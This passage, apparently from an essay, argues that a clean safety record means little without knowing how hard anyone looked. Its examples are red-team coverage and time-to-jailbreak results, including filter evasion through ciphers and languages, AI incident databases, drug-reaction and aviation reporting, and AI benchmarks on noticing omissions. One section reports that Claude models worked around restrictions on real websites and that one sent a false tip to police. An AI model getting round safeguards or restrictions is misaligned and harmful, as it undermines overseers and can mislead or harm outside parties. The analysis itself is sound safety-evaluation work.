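Sorting red-team attempts into a grid of possible combinations shows what the testers left out, which a count of attempts doesn't. As a made-up example, suppose a model's users can write in 20 languages, send text, images or audio, and have conversations of one message, a few messages or many. The model may have no tools, or it may be able to search the web, run code or send email. With ten types of harm, the grid has 20 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 10 = 7,200 cells.

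A red team makes 5,000 attempts, of which 4,000 use English text and no tools. Those 4,000 cover only 30 cells, about 133 attempts in each. The remaining 1,000 attempts can reach at most 1,000 other cells, so at least 6,170 of the grid's 7,200 cells, or 86%, are untested. The absence of reported breaks in those cells is no evidence about them unless a weakness there would also show up in the cells the team tested.

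One attempt in a cell isn't much better than none. If an attack works once in 20 tries, a single attempt has a 5% chance of revealing it, and the team would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance. Making 59 attempts in every cell would take about 425,000 attempts in total.

The team can make fewer attempts by testing just 200 cells, carefully chosen so that every pair of settings appears together at least once, such as Swahili with web search, or audio with long conversations. At 59 attempts per cell, that takes 11,800 attempts. However, this method can miss a weakness that appears only when three or more settings coincide.

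Red-teamers can also start where the safeguards are probably weakest. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, notes that a filter is often a weaker model than the one it guards. An attacker may therefore be able to use a language or code that the model understands and the filter doesn't. Ciphers, for example, were among the most successful methods in Anthropic's public challenge. A team that tests only in English can't find out whether the filter understands the model's other languages.

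Large studies can cover one side of the grid very well. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used four families of automated attack on two Anthropic models, with 7,826 harmful requests across ten types of harm, an average of nearly 800 per type. But the number of requests doesn't show how many languages were tested. UK AISI also found that some models answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak, so there can be gaps even within one type of harm.

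### Hours until the first break

AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. A reader who knows this might be 97% sure that a new model can be broken. If a red team with a 90% chance of finding a weakness when one exists (*d* = 0.9) then finds nothing, the reader should still be 76% sure. It is more useful to ask how much effort it takes to break the model than whether it can be broken.

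AISI compared two models released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. On the older model, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a publicly known attack that worked across requests about biological misuse. Breaking the newer one took more than seven hours and required a new attack.

The most recent results mainly concern hacking. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how AISI's red team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. According to The Decoder, the model was GPT-5.5, and the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. GPT-5.6 followed in July 2026. According to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's own report, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of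 testing up to the launch, some within hours. AISI had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning it knew something about how the safeguards worked internally.

A time to first break is more informative than "no break found", which could be due to a strong safeguard or a weak team. If AISI's expert had stopped after six hours, the test would have found no break in the newer of the two models. The seven-hour figure shows that the expert could break the model, and roughly how long someone with similar skills would need. AISI expects a beginner to need far longer.

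AISI puts the difference between the two models at about 40 times, but a single break time per model is very little data. If an expert is equally likely to find a break in any hour of searching, these two times are compatible with a true ratio anywhere from just over 1 to about 1,600. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because the older model fell to a method that was already public, not to a lucky find. A second expert's time for each model would still reduce it a lot.

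Testers can measure the effort in money too. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost to reliably jailbreak four models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 each cost less than $300 to break, and Grok 4.5 cost only $24 in its weakest area. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for either model below an estimated $14,000.

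GPT-5.6 therefore has a clean record in FAR.AI's test, but AISI broke it in every round. Both results can be right, because AISI had more inside information and OpenAI may have fixed some of the weaknesses before the launch. A buyer who had read only the leaderboard would have learned something useful, that GPT-5.6 Sol was much harder to break than Grok 4.5, but might also have concluded that nobody had broken it.

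### Is rising effort progress?

Developers can fairly say that no safeguard is unbreakable and that raising the time needed to break one from minutes to hours is real progress. A search that takes an expert seven hours will defeat most casual attackers and give the developer time to notice them. Anthropic left its filters unchanged during the public challenge, but in normal use it could investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger them and then fix the weakness. AISI adds that strong safeguards on the most capable models give society time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available.

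The progress is uneven, though. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of AISI's red team, reports that one model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The time to a first break also measures only the first attacker's effort. If that person publishes the method, then until the developer blocks it, the next attacker may need only minutes. When anyone can download a model, the developer can't fix the copies people already have.

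The six-hour result for GPT-5.5 and the earlier seven-hour result cover different domains, one hacking and the other biology, so they don't show that progress has stopped. OpenAI reports that its later model Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its own set of hacking jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement against those attacks. But several of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well against a fixed set of attacks, so the time an outside team needs to break Astra would be better evidence.

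### What a red-team report has to state

Sharma and colleagues describe their test of the prototype in enough detail for a reader to judge how strongly the lack of reported failures supports its safety. Their account also shows why each detail matters.

| What a reader needs to know | What they report | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Who searched | 183 active testers, from 405 invited | "Active" meant blocked at least three times, which leaves out anyone too skilled to be blocked |
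| For how long | About 4,720 hours | The estimate relies partly on testers' own reports and may be too high |
| With what access | A description of the system's design, and usually one retry after feedback | Some attackers may know more, or get more tries |
| For what reward | Up to $15,000 per report, $95,000 paid in all | Testers were paid for half the detail, so had little reason to look for more |
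| What counted as a break | One method that answers all ten questions | Partial breaks don't appear in the headline |
| What was left out | Everything except a chatbot with preset questions | Models that use tools may fail differently |

A report also has to specify which version each team tested. Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI for red-teaming "various versions" of the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, their paper on the successor to these filters. A clean result for one version is weaker evidence about the next, as it is for self-driving cars when their software changes.

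People may disagree about what counts as a break. Anthropic noted in 2026 that there was no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is, and proposed a draft scale for hacking. The scale scores how much the attacker gains, how many tasks the method works on, how much work it takes to turn the method into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. With such a scale, a report could list minor breaks instead of leaving them out.

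A dispute over Claude Fable 5 shows the need for one. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that a researcher claimed to have jailbroken the model and that Anthropic rejected the claim. The company said that some of the outputs didn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. The first point is plausible, because Anthropic explains in its system card that when the filters detect a hacking request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

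Anthropic also said that a wider review of recent use had found no evidence that anyone had got genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards. But a jailbreak that evades the filters might also evade the review, so to interpret this result, readers would need to know how often the review catches jailbreaks that Anthropic's own staff have planted.

The grader needs checking as well. In the public challenge, Claude judged whether an answer was detailed enough to be harmful, and it refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% for one question. Anthropic reviewed the records and found that rerunning the grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions. Because Anthropic published that figure, readers can see that the refusals had little effect on the result.

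A clean report would be even more useful if it included the coverage grid, with its empty cells, and the time the same team took to break an older model with known weaknesses. If the team broke the old model in ten minutes and found nothing in 200 hours on the new one, the new safeguards are probably much stronger. If it couldn't break the old model either, its failure to break the new one is hardly evidence that the new one is safer.

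## Incident databases and the failures they miss

Red-teamers try to find an AI system's failures before it harms anyone. A buyer can also search several public databases for harm that the system has already done. It is hard to tell how much these databases miss, because nobody has a fuller list to compare them with. Medicine does have fuller lists for some kinds of harm.

### Drug reactions that nobody reported

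Doctors who suspect that a drug has harmed a patient can report it to a national or local scheme. Researchers find out how many reactions these schemes miss by closely monitoring a group of patients, counting the harmful reactions and checking how many were reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviews 37 such studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of the reactions went unreported, and in the middle half of the studies the figure ranged from 82% to 98%.

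If a scheme receives reports of 6% of reactions, and each reaction is reported independently, a drug has to cause about 50 reactions before there is a 95% chance of at least one report. A new drug with no reports could therefore have harmed dozens of people.

Evidence is mixed on whether doctors report serious drug reactions more reliably than minor ones. Some studies in general practice found that 80% of the more serious reactions went unreported, compared with 95% of all reactions. In hospitals, 95% of serious reactions still went unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study in which the national scheme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction that destroys the skin. At one Australian centre, by contrast, staff had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. Such different figures for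 similar illnesses suggest that reporting depends heavily on the people and procedures in each place.

Many unreported drug reactions may be minor. *Active monitoring vs. spontaneous reporting of antineoplastic drug–related adverse drug reactions*, a Chinese study of cancer drugs, found 160 reactions through active monitoring and 50 through ordinary reporting in the same period. The difference was largest for mild reactions (95 against 15). For severe reactions it was 20 against 15, so someone interested only in those would have had much less reason to distrust the ordinary reports.

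### Hospitals that look harder and appear worse

After an operation, a patient may develop a blood clot in a vein, which can be fatal if it travels to the lungs. Many US hospitals publish how often their patients develop these clots. But some clots cause no symptoms, so the number a hospital finds depends partly on how often it scans its patients.

*Evaluation of surveillance bias and the validity of the venous thromboembolism quality measure* (Bilimoria, Chung and colleagues, 2013) examined insurance claims for 954,926 surgical patients at 2,786 hospitals and divided the hospitals into quarters by how often they scanned for clots.

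| | Quarter that scanned least | Quarter that scanned most |
|---|---|---|
| Scans per 1,000 patients | 32 | 167 |
| Clots found per 1,000 patients | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| Clots found per 100 scans | 16 | 8 |

The last row is approximate because Bilimoria and colleagues adjusted the clot rates for differences in patients' risk. For every 1,000 patients, the hospitals that scanned most did 135 more scans than those that scanned least and found 8.5 more clots, or one more clot for every 16 extra scans. The hospitals that scanned least had therefore probably missed some clots.

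Causation could also run the other way, since a hospital whose patients have more clots will order more scans, and the risk adjustment may not have fully removed this effect. But hospitals with more signs of quality, such as accreditations, also recorded more clots (6.4 per 1,000 patients, compared with 4.8 at those with the fewest), even though they gave preventive treatment slightly more often. A patient who chose a hospital by its clot rate would have tended to avoid these hospitals.

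*Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review, reports higher rates of blood clots where doctors scanned more. Doctors found clots in 5.5% of patients when they scanned only those with a medical reason, in 15.1% when they scanned everyone on the seventh day, and in 20.7% when they scanned everyone twice a week. The two higher figures come from one study each. Routine scanning also hasn't reduced the number of clots that reach the lungs, so some of the extra clots may be harmless. A hospital that scans less will look safer because it finds fewer clots, but its patients aren't necessarily worse off.

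### Why aviation wants more reports

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had a narrow escape, and the airline shared the details only within the company. That December, TWA flight 514 crashed into a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board (Hooey, 2021, *Aviation Safety Reporting System*). NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the United incident as foreshadowing the crash.

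In 1976 NASA and the FAA, the US aviation regulator, set up a confidential reporting system for pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others. They send their reports to NASA, which removes the names and destroys the originals. Someone who breaks a rule and reports it within ten days won't be fined or lose their licence for it if the violation was unintentional, involved no crime or accident, and was their first in five years.

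NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days of its Aviation Safety Reporting System and 8,841 a month in 2023, but flying did not become 22 times more dangerous. Reports also fell by 39% in 2020, presumably because the pandemic grounded many aircraft. SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns against statistical claims that rely only on the number of reports.

More reports can make flying safer, because somebody can fix a hazard before it causes an accident. In 2023 NASA passed on a warning about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport. The airport replied that it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway's edge. If an airport has no such reports, its markings may be clear, or pilots may not have reported the confusing ones.

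It is harder to show that organisations with more reports are safer. Suppose that crews at one airline make 300 mistakes a year and report 10% of them, while crews at another make 100 and report 60%. The second airline is safer, but it files 60 reports while the first files 30. According to Barnett and Wang's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), the rate of reported incidents and accidents at major US airlines doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while a passenger's risk of dying fell by two thirds.

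They also compared airlines with one another between 1990 and early 1996. Airlines with more non-fatal events had a slightly lower death risk, with a correlation of −0.10 for minor incidents and −0.34 for serious accidents. More honest reporting probably doesn't explain this, because the link would then be strongest for minor incidents, which a crew can keep quiet about, and weakest for serious accidents, which are hard to hide. Chance is a more likely explanation, given how few airlines and fatal crashes there were. The *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study Index*, an analysis of US aviation data, presents the same correlations and warns against taking them literally.

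Hospital data also show no clear link between reporting rates and safety. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) examined 5.9 million reports from hospitals in England. In 2011, the year it covered most closely, a hospital's reporting rate had no significant association with its death rate or its patients' satisfaction. Staff reported more where they thought the hospital encouraged reports and kept them confidential, and less where they thought it punished people involved in incidents, but these correlations were weak, at 0.26 or below. Howell and colleagues conclude that nobody should use reporting rates to judge a hospital's safety. Neither an unusually low rate nor a high one therefore shows that a hospital is safe.

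### How AI incidents get into a database

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, hoping that AI companies could learn from one another's failures as airlines do. He looks back on the project in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026). The database defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. Anyone can submit a news story or other public document through a web form. Editors then decide whether to accept it and whether it describes a new incident or one already listed.

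By March 2025 the database contained 962 incidents, based on 4,743 reports. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed all of them and found that a handful of people had submitted hundreds of reports each, while most had submitted only one. The most active were current or former editors. One prolific submitter said they stopped looking for more reports about an incident when new articles added nothing interesting, or when they ran out of time.

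The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a more automated monitor. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Software then picks out events in which AI caused harm or might cause it. Ledford (2025) notes in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* that the headline and summary for each incident come from the outlet with the most web traffic.

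An AI failure therefore seldom reaches either collection unless a journalist writes about it. A capture-recapture estimate of the total number of failures, based on the overlap between the two collections, would probably be too low because both are most likely to include famous cases.

Even when a case gets into a database, the entry may leave out important facts. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between facts that outsiders can't get and facts that nobody can get. A company may know which version of a model failed but not publish it. The company may also never have recorded what the user typed, and then even a legal duty to report wouldn't recover that information. It can also be impossible to establish whether the harm would have happened without the AI.

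Other harms don't fit into a list of separate events. If a video site's recommendations make millions of people slightly more inclined to believe a false story, no individual may be able to point to an injury. A single entry can also cover an enormous number of failures. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was at one point producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour, all of which a database could list as one incident.

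### Whose failures get recorded

Nearly all the reports in the AI Incident Database are in English, according to Richards and colleagues. The database does include some cases from non-English-speaking countries, such as fake nude photos of girls in a Spanish town and a discriminatory algorithm that helped Dutch officials wrongly accuse thousands of families of fraud. But the Spanish photos led to a criminal investigation, and the Dutch scandal brought down a government. A chatbot that gives a Vietnamese farmer bad advice about pesticides is much less likely to appear in an English-language newspaper.

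Large companies are prominent too. Richards and colleagues listed 16 big technology companies, including Google, Meta, Tesla and OpenAI, and found that at least one of them had developed or operated the AI in 35% of incidents. Tesla crashes alone account for at least 41 incidents. These companies also have a great many users, so the 35% figure doesn't prove that journalists favour stories about famous companies.

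The chance that an incident is reported can greatly affect how much evidence of safety an empty record provides. Suppose that two chatbots have each caused 20 harmful incidents. Each incident has a 10% chance of reaching the database if the chatbot comes from a famous company, and a 0.5% chance if it comes from a company that few journalists have heard of. The probability that at least one incident gets in, *d*, is then 88% for the famous company's chatbot and 10% for the other. If neither appears in the database, the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is about 8 for the first, which is somewhat reassuring, and 1.1 for the second, which is hardly reassuring at all.

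Booth reports that the developer was unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023. When a fraudster uses a fake video on Facebook, news stories tend to name Facebook's owner, Meta, but not the tool that produced the video. The makers of such tools can therefore have clean records even when their products cause a lot of harm.

Editors' interests also affect which incidents are listed. The database includes seven incidents involving police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues think this may reflect the choices of a small group of editors who submitted many of the reports about police technology.

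Ledford found large differences between sectors in harm to workers. The OECD monitor listed 600 US incidents affecting workers between January 2023 and August 2024, many of them in arts and entertainment. Ledford thinks news coverage probably exaggerates that sector's share, because Hollywood strikes over AI were reported worldwide, while a change to the software that sets warehouse shifts may not be reported even locally. The monitor marked 35% of the 600 as future threats, so the total includes many harms that hadn't happened.

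In the AI Incident Database, Ledford found only 57 incidents of harm to workers among the 721 then listed. The two totals aren't comparable, because Ledford excluded harms that hadn't yet happened and the two collections cover different periods and places. The collections also differ in how easy they are to search. The AI Incident Database had no filter for workers, so Ledford tried seven search terms and read the results. A search for "hiring" returned 44 incidents, of which 21 were about harm to workers. "Scheduling" returned six, all of them relevant. Someone who searched only for "scheduling" would have missed 51 of the 57 incidents.

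### Why a rising count is hard to read

According to Booth, incident reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that part of the increase reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

The number of recorded incidents equals the amount of AI use, times the failure rate per use, times the share of failures that get recorded. If recorded incidents rise 50% a year, there are 2.25 times as many after two years. Suppose that over those two years, use of AI tripled and the share of failures that journalists covered grew by half. The failure rate per use would then have halved, since 3 × 1.5 × 0.5 = 2.25. These figures for use and coverage are invented, and others could imply a higher failure rate, so the count alone can't show whether the failure rate rose or fell.

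A fall in reports is just as hard to interpret. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and discrimination by AI fell in 2025. These problems may have become less common, or journalists may have stopped treating them as news. Atherton worries about present harms becoming "part of the background noise".

The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a different method that its monitor used before November 2024, so a trend that crosses that date could partly reflect the change in method. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, also from the OECD, sorts media reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Because the shares must add up to 100%, rapid growth in coverage of fake videos can lower the share for health or privacy even when just as many people are harmed in those areas as before.

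### Lawsuits as a reason for silence

McGregor hoped that companies and governments would collect and share incidents, but eight years later few do. The database's editors have asked developers and operators to respond publicly to incidents, but Richards and colleagues found that only five of the 163 reports labelled as responses were official statements from the organisations responsible.

McGregor's explanation begins with liability law. Someone suing a company for damages has to show that its product caused harm, and in a US lawsuit each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A careful internal account of how and why an AI system hurt someone can therefore help the injured person's lawyers as well as the engineers who want to prevent it from happening again, and a company that never writes one has less to hand over.

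The legal risk has grown. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, with roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits pending. McGregor also points to lawsuits against OpenAI and a settlement by Character.AI, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide.

This argument is based on incentives rather than a survey of companies, and McGregor has an interest in getting more of them to contribute. Companies may also stay silent to protect their reputations, or because nobody requires them to report. But aviation supports the argument, since the designers of its reporting system thought it necessary to limit penalties. Lawsuits can also make failures public, because court documents may contain details that a company would never have published. Paeth and colleagues include legal allegations among the public sources their editors use.

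McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. In the meantime, many companies collect complaints and bug reports without calling them incidents. Either practice could make products safer, but neither would add to the public record, so outsiders still couldn't distinguish a company that had fixed many failures from one that had never looked for any.

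Governments have long helped to collect reports of software vulnerabilities, for example through the CVE system, and hardly anyone objects because companies benefit too. A public list of injuries is more contentious because it could help people sue powerful companies. McGregor therefore recommends that governments begin with AI security incidents and expand later. That may be the most realistic course, but a record limited to security would omit harms such as a chatbot encouraging an eating disorder. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would define types of AI incident and prepare for federal reporting, starting with voluntary measures.

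### What the law requires companies to report

Some reporting is already compulsory, though only for the most serious cases.

| Law | Who has to report | What they have to report | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million | "Critical safety incidents" | 72 hours |
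| The EU's AI Act | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Serious incidents" | 15 days for most high-risk systems, less for deaths |

The New York details come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's law counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and this leads to death or injury.
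- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes to pass, meaning roughly that one event kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Most cases in the AI Incident Database, such as faked videos, wrongful arrests and racist chatbot replies, fall far below this threshold. If one person dies after a chatbot encourages them to harm themselves, California's law probably doesn't require a report either, because nobody stole the model or lost control of it.

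The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader. It covers cases where an AI system directly or indirectly causes a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A hiring program that illegally discriminates could therefore count in Europe but not in California. Near misses and minor injuries still don't have to be reported, nor do failures of many systems that the law doesn't classify as high-risk.

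A report to an authority may also not reach the public. California exempts these reports from public records requests and plans to publish only anonymous annual summaries, starting in 2027. A buyer who finds no public record of incidents involving a model can't tell whether its developer has reported one to the state.

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends combining compulsory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public, because each kind misses cases that another might include. It notes that voluntary reporting in healthcare left out incidents and produced data that were hard to compare. Combining the three would raise *d*, but they would all still miss failures that nobody had noticed.

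### A false tip to the police

In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website that collects information about unsolved murders. The website marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic found by reviewing its logs. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by the company on 9 October 2026, reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal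 evaluations.

Someone who searched for such incidents in August would have found no record of the tip. The police were unlikely to notice it because it was labeled as spam, and nobody had been injured who might have complained to a journalist. Nobody died and no catastrophe followed, so the case also appears to fall below California's threshold. It became public because Anthropic had kept logs, searched them and published what it found.

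The search could find only failures that the logs had recorded and the searchers recognised, so there may have been others. But a company that never searched its logs would now have a cleaner public record than Anthropic, just as the hospitals that scanned least had the lowest clot rates. In October 2026 METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that outside testers had found that OpenAI did not monitor some of its models' activity inside the company, so the absence of alarms from that activity was little evidence of safety.

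## How people and AI systems reason from silence

A manager who hears that a company's monitors have raised no alarms ought to ask how much activity those monitors cover. Psychologists have studied whether people consider this, and recent experiments test AI systems on similar problems.

### When people know how much testing there was

Logic textbooks often list the "argument from ignorance" as a fallacy. A typical example is that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) argues that some such arguments are legitimate and that the textbook examples are merely weak. In its experiment, participants read dialogues about matters such as whether a drug has side effects. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) reports that these participants took account of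 whether there had been one test or 50, as Bayes' rule predicts. This doesn't show that they changed their minds by the right amount, which depends on how likely each test was to find a side effect and whether all 50 could have missed it for the same reason.

Hahn and colleagues then varied the source of the evidence instead of the amount. They asked 73 students and staff at Cardiff University to rate from 0 to 10 how convinced a character in a dialogue should be. The average rating was 5.58 when the evidence came from a reliable source, such as a research body, and 3.21 when it came from a poor one, such as television interviews with passers-by. These averages include both arguments from positive evidence and arguments from silence.

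Another of their experiments concerned how complete a record is. Suppose a colleague hasn't said he will miss the staff picnic. If everyone has replied to the invitation, he is coming, but if nobody has replied yet, his silence isn't evidence either way. Hahn and colleagues gave 72 students arguments about a train timetable, a library catalogue, hospital notes and a newspaper archive, and the students drew conclusions from silence more readily for some than for others. They were fairly willing to conclude that a book was on the shelf because the catalogue didn't list it as absent (6.16 out of 10), but less willing to conclude that it was absent because the catalogue didn't list it as present (4.0).

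*Damned by Faint Praise* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) tested whether people consider what a source would have known. Ninety-five students read about James, who was applying to study mathematics at university. Some then read a reference that mentioned only that he was punctual and tried to look smart. They became less inclined to admit him when the reference came from the teacher who had taught him maths for his final two years of school, but their ratings didn't reliably change when it came from a tutor who met him once a term. The evidence that the writer's identity made a difference was fairly weak, but the pattern makes sense, because the teacher would have known whether James was good at maths and the tutor might not.

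*When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017), by Anne Hsu and colleagues, tested whether people consider how surprising an absence is. Something that hasn't happened may be impossible, or it may be possible and just not have happened yet. People's judgments between these explanations broadly matched a simple Bayesian model, in which an absence is stronger evidence of impossibility when it was less likely to occur by chance.

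An example from *When something is missing* (Hsu, 2017) helps show why such absences are easy to miss. Everyone in a pub drinks both light and dark beer, except for one person who drinks only light. None of that person's orders is odd in itself. If regulars choose dark beer half the time, ten light beers in a row would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. If they choose it one time in ten, the same run would happen 35% of the time, so it would be very weak evidence that the person avoids dark beer.

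### When nobody mentions what is missing

In a 1978 experiment, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start and asked how often each was to blame. People who saw the full diagram attributed 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a version without three of the branches, which the first group had blamed for 39% of failures. The second group should have attributed about 47% to "all other problems", but they attributed only 14%. Professional mechanics also underestimated how much was missing.

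David Sanbonmatsu, Frank Kardes and colleagues studied the same tendency in consumers and called it *omission neglect*. People who read a short, favourable description of a product often form a strong opinion without noticing that the description leaves out important features. In *Debiasing Omission Neglect* (2006), Kardes and colleagues found that people made more moderate judgments if they thought about their criteria before reading the description.

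When people judge whether two things are related, they also tend to give the most weight to cases where both are present and the least to cases where both are absent. McKenzie and Mikkelsen (2007), in *A Bayesian view of covariation assessment*, describe this as one of the most robust findings in the field. For someone wondering whether audits lead to CVEs, the cases where both are absent are the libraries with no audit and no CVEs. Giving these libraries little weight can be reasonable if most libraries are like that, since one more is no surprise. But a developer who overlooks them may never learn how often libraries with no listed CVEs have lacked scrutiny.

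### Near misses and the Challenger disaster

A near miss can leave the same record as a success. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley studied this in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They asked people to assess a manager who had cut corners on an unmanned spacecraft. In one version the mission succeeded, in another it failed, and in a third a flaw appeared but the mission survived by luck. People judged the manager much the same after the near miss as after the success, although the manager had made the same decisions in every version. In a second task, people who knew about earlier near misses were more willing to drive a Mars rover through dangerous weather.

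The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers.

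The shuttles had already flown 24 times without a loss. The chance of this was 79% if the engineers were right and almost 100% if the managers were right. The likelihood ratio in favour of the managers was therefore less than 1.3, so the flights could hardly settle the disagreement. Even if the risk had been 1 in 10 per flight, there would have been about an 8% chance of 24 safe flights in a row.

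The flight record also contained warnings. After some flights, engineers found that hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Officials took these flights as evidence that such damage was safe. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a ring had failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the rings to erode. "Erosion was a clue that something was wrong," he wrote in the appendix, and nobody understood it well enough to know that it would stop at a third next time.

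### Weighing scrutiny and asking about it

These findings are compatible, because people seem to take scrutiny into account when somebody tells them about it but seldom ask about it themselves. Oaksford and Hahn's participants knew how many tests there had been, and Harris and colleagues' participants knew how well the referee knew James. The people who saw the incomplete car diagram had to notice for themselves that something was missing.

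The reference letter is a partial exception to this pattern. Nobody told the participants that it should have discussed maths, but they could work that out from knowing what a maths teacher's reference is for. Fewer people know what an adequate security audit would include. *Making Absence Visible* (2026) argues that noticing an absence depends on such expectations, and that software for explaining data rarely helps people form them. A page that shows "0 CVEs" could help by also showing "no published audit".

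### AI models and missing text

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find deleted text. Each model received a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines missing, and had to list the missing lines. The 4,302 documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to computer code. To score 100, a model had to list every missing line and no others.

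The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on, averaged 71.2. No model scored above 40 on the code changes. Three of the models also had to find lines that Fu and colleagues had added, and scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code.

Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because a language model works by directing attention to pieces of text, and a deleted line leaves nothing to attend to. When they put a marker in each gap, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on code rose from 35.7 to 64.9. That fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since the marker also showed where to look.

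These scores don't show how well current models do, because in June 2026 the leaderboard for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still had 2025 models in the top places. An agent that can run programs could avoid the problem, because a simple program can compare two documents and list every missing line.

Such a program can't help when there is no complete copy to compare with. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied AI systems that check medical notes against a transcript of the consultation. They made pairs of notes that differed by one error and recorded how often a checker gave the flawed note the lower score. Guessing would succeed half the time. Across eight designs, the checkers succeeded 79% to 94% of the time when the error was something added or altered, but only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Different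 wording and repeated votes didn't solve this. Doctors in an earlier study had caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the weakness may be specific to AI checkers.

The AI did better when it had to list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two such methods flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones. If half of all notes had an omission, a note that passed this check would still have a 40% chance of having one.

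### When a silent record contradicts the evidence

*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) came closer to testing how AI models treat a silent record. In the test, an AI judge had to check an answer that cited a technical standard for the internet after a newer standard had replaced it. The judge could read the titles, dates and summaries of both standards, but the researchers had removed any sentence saying that one replaced the other.

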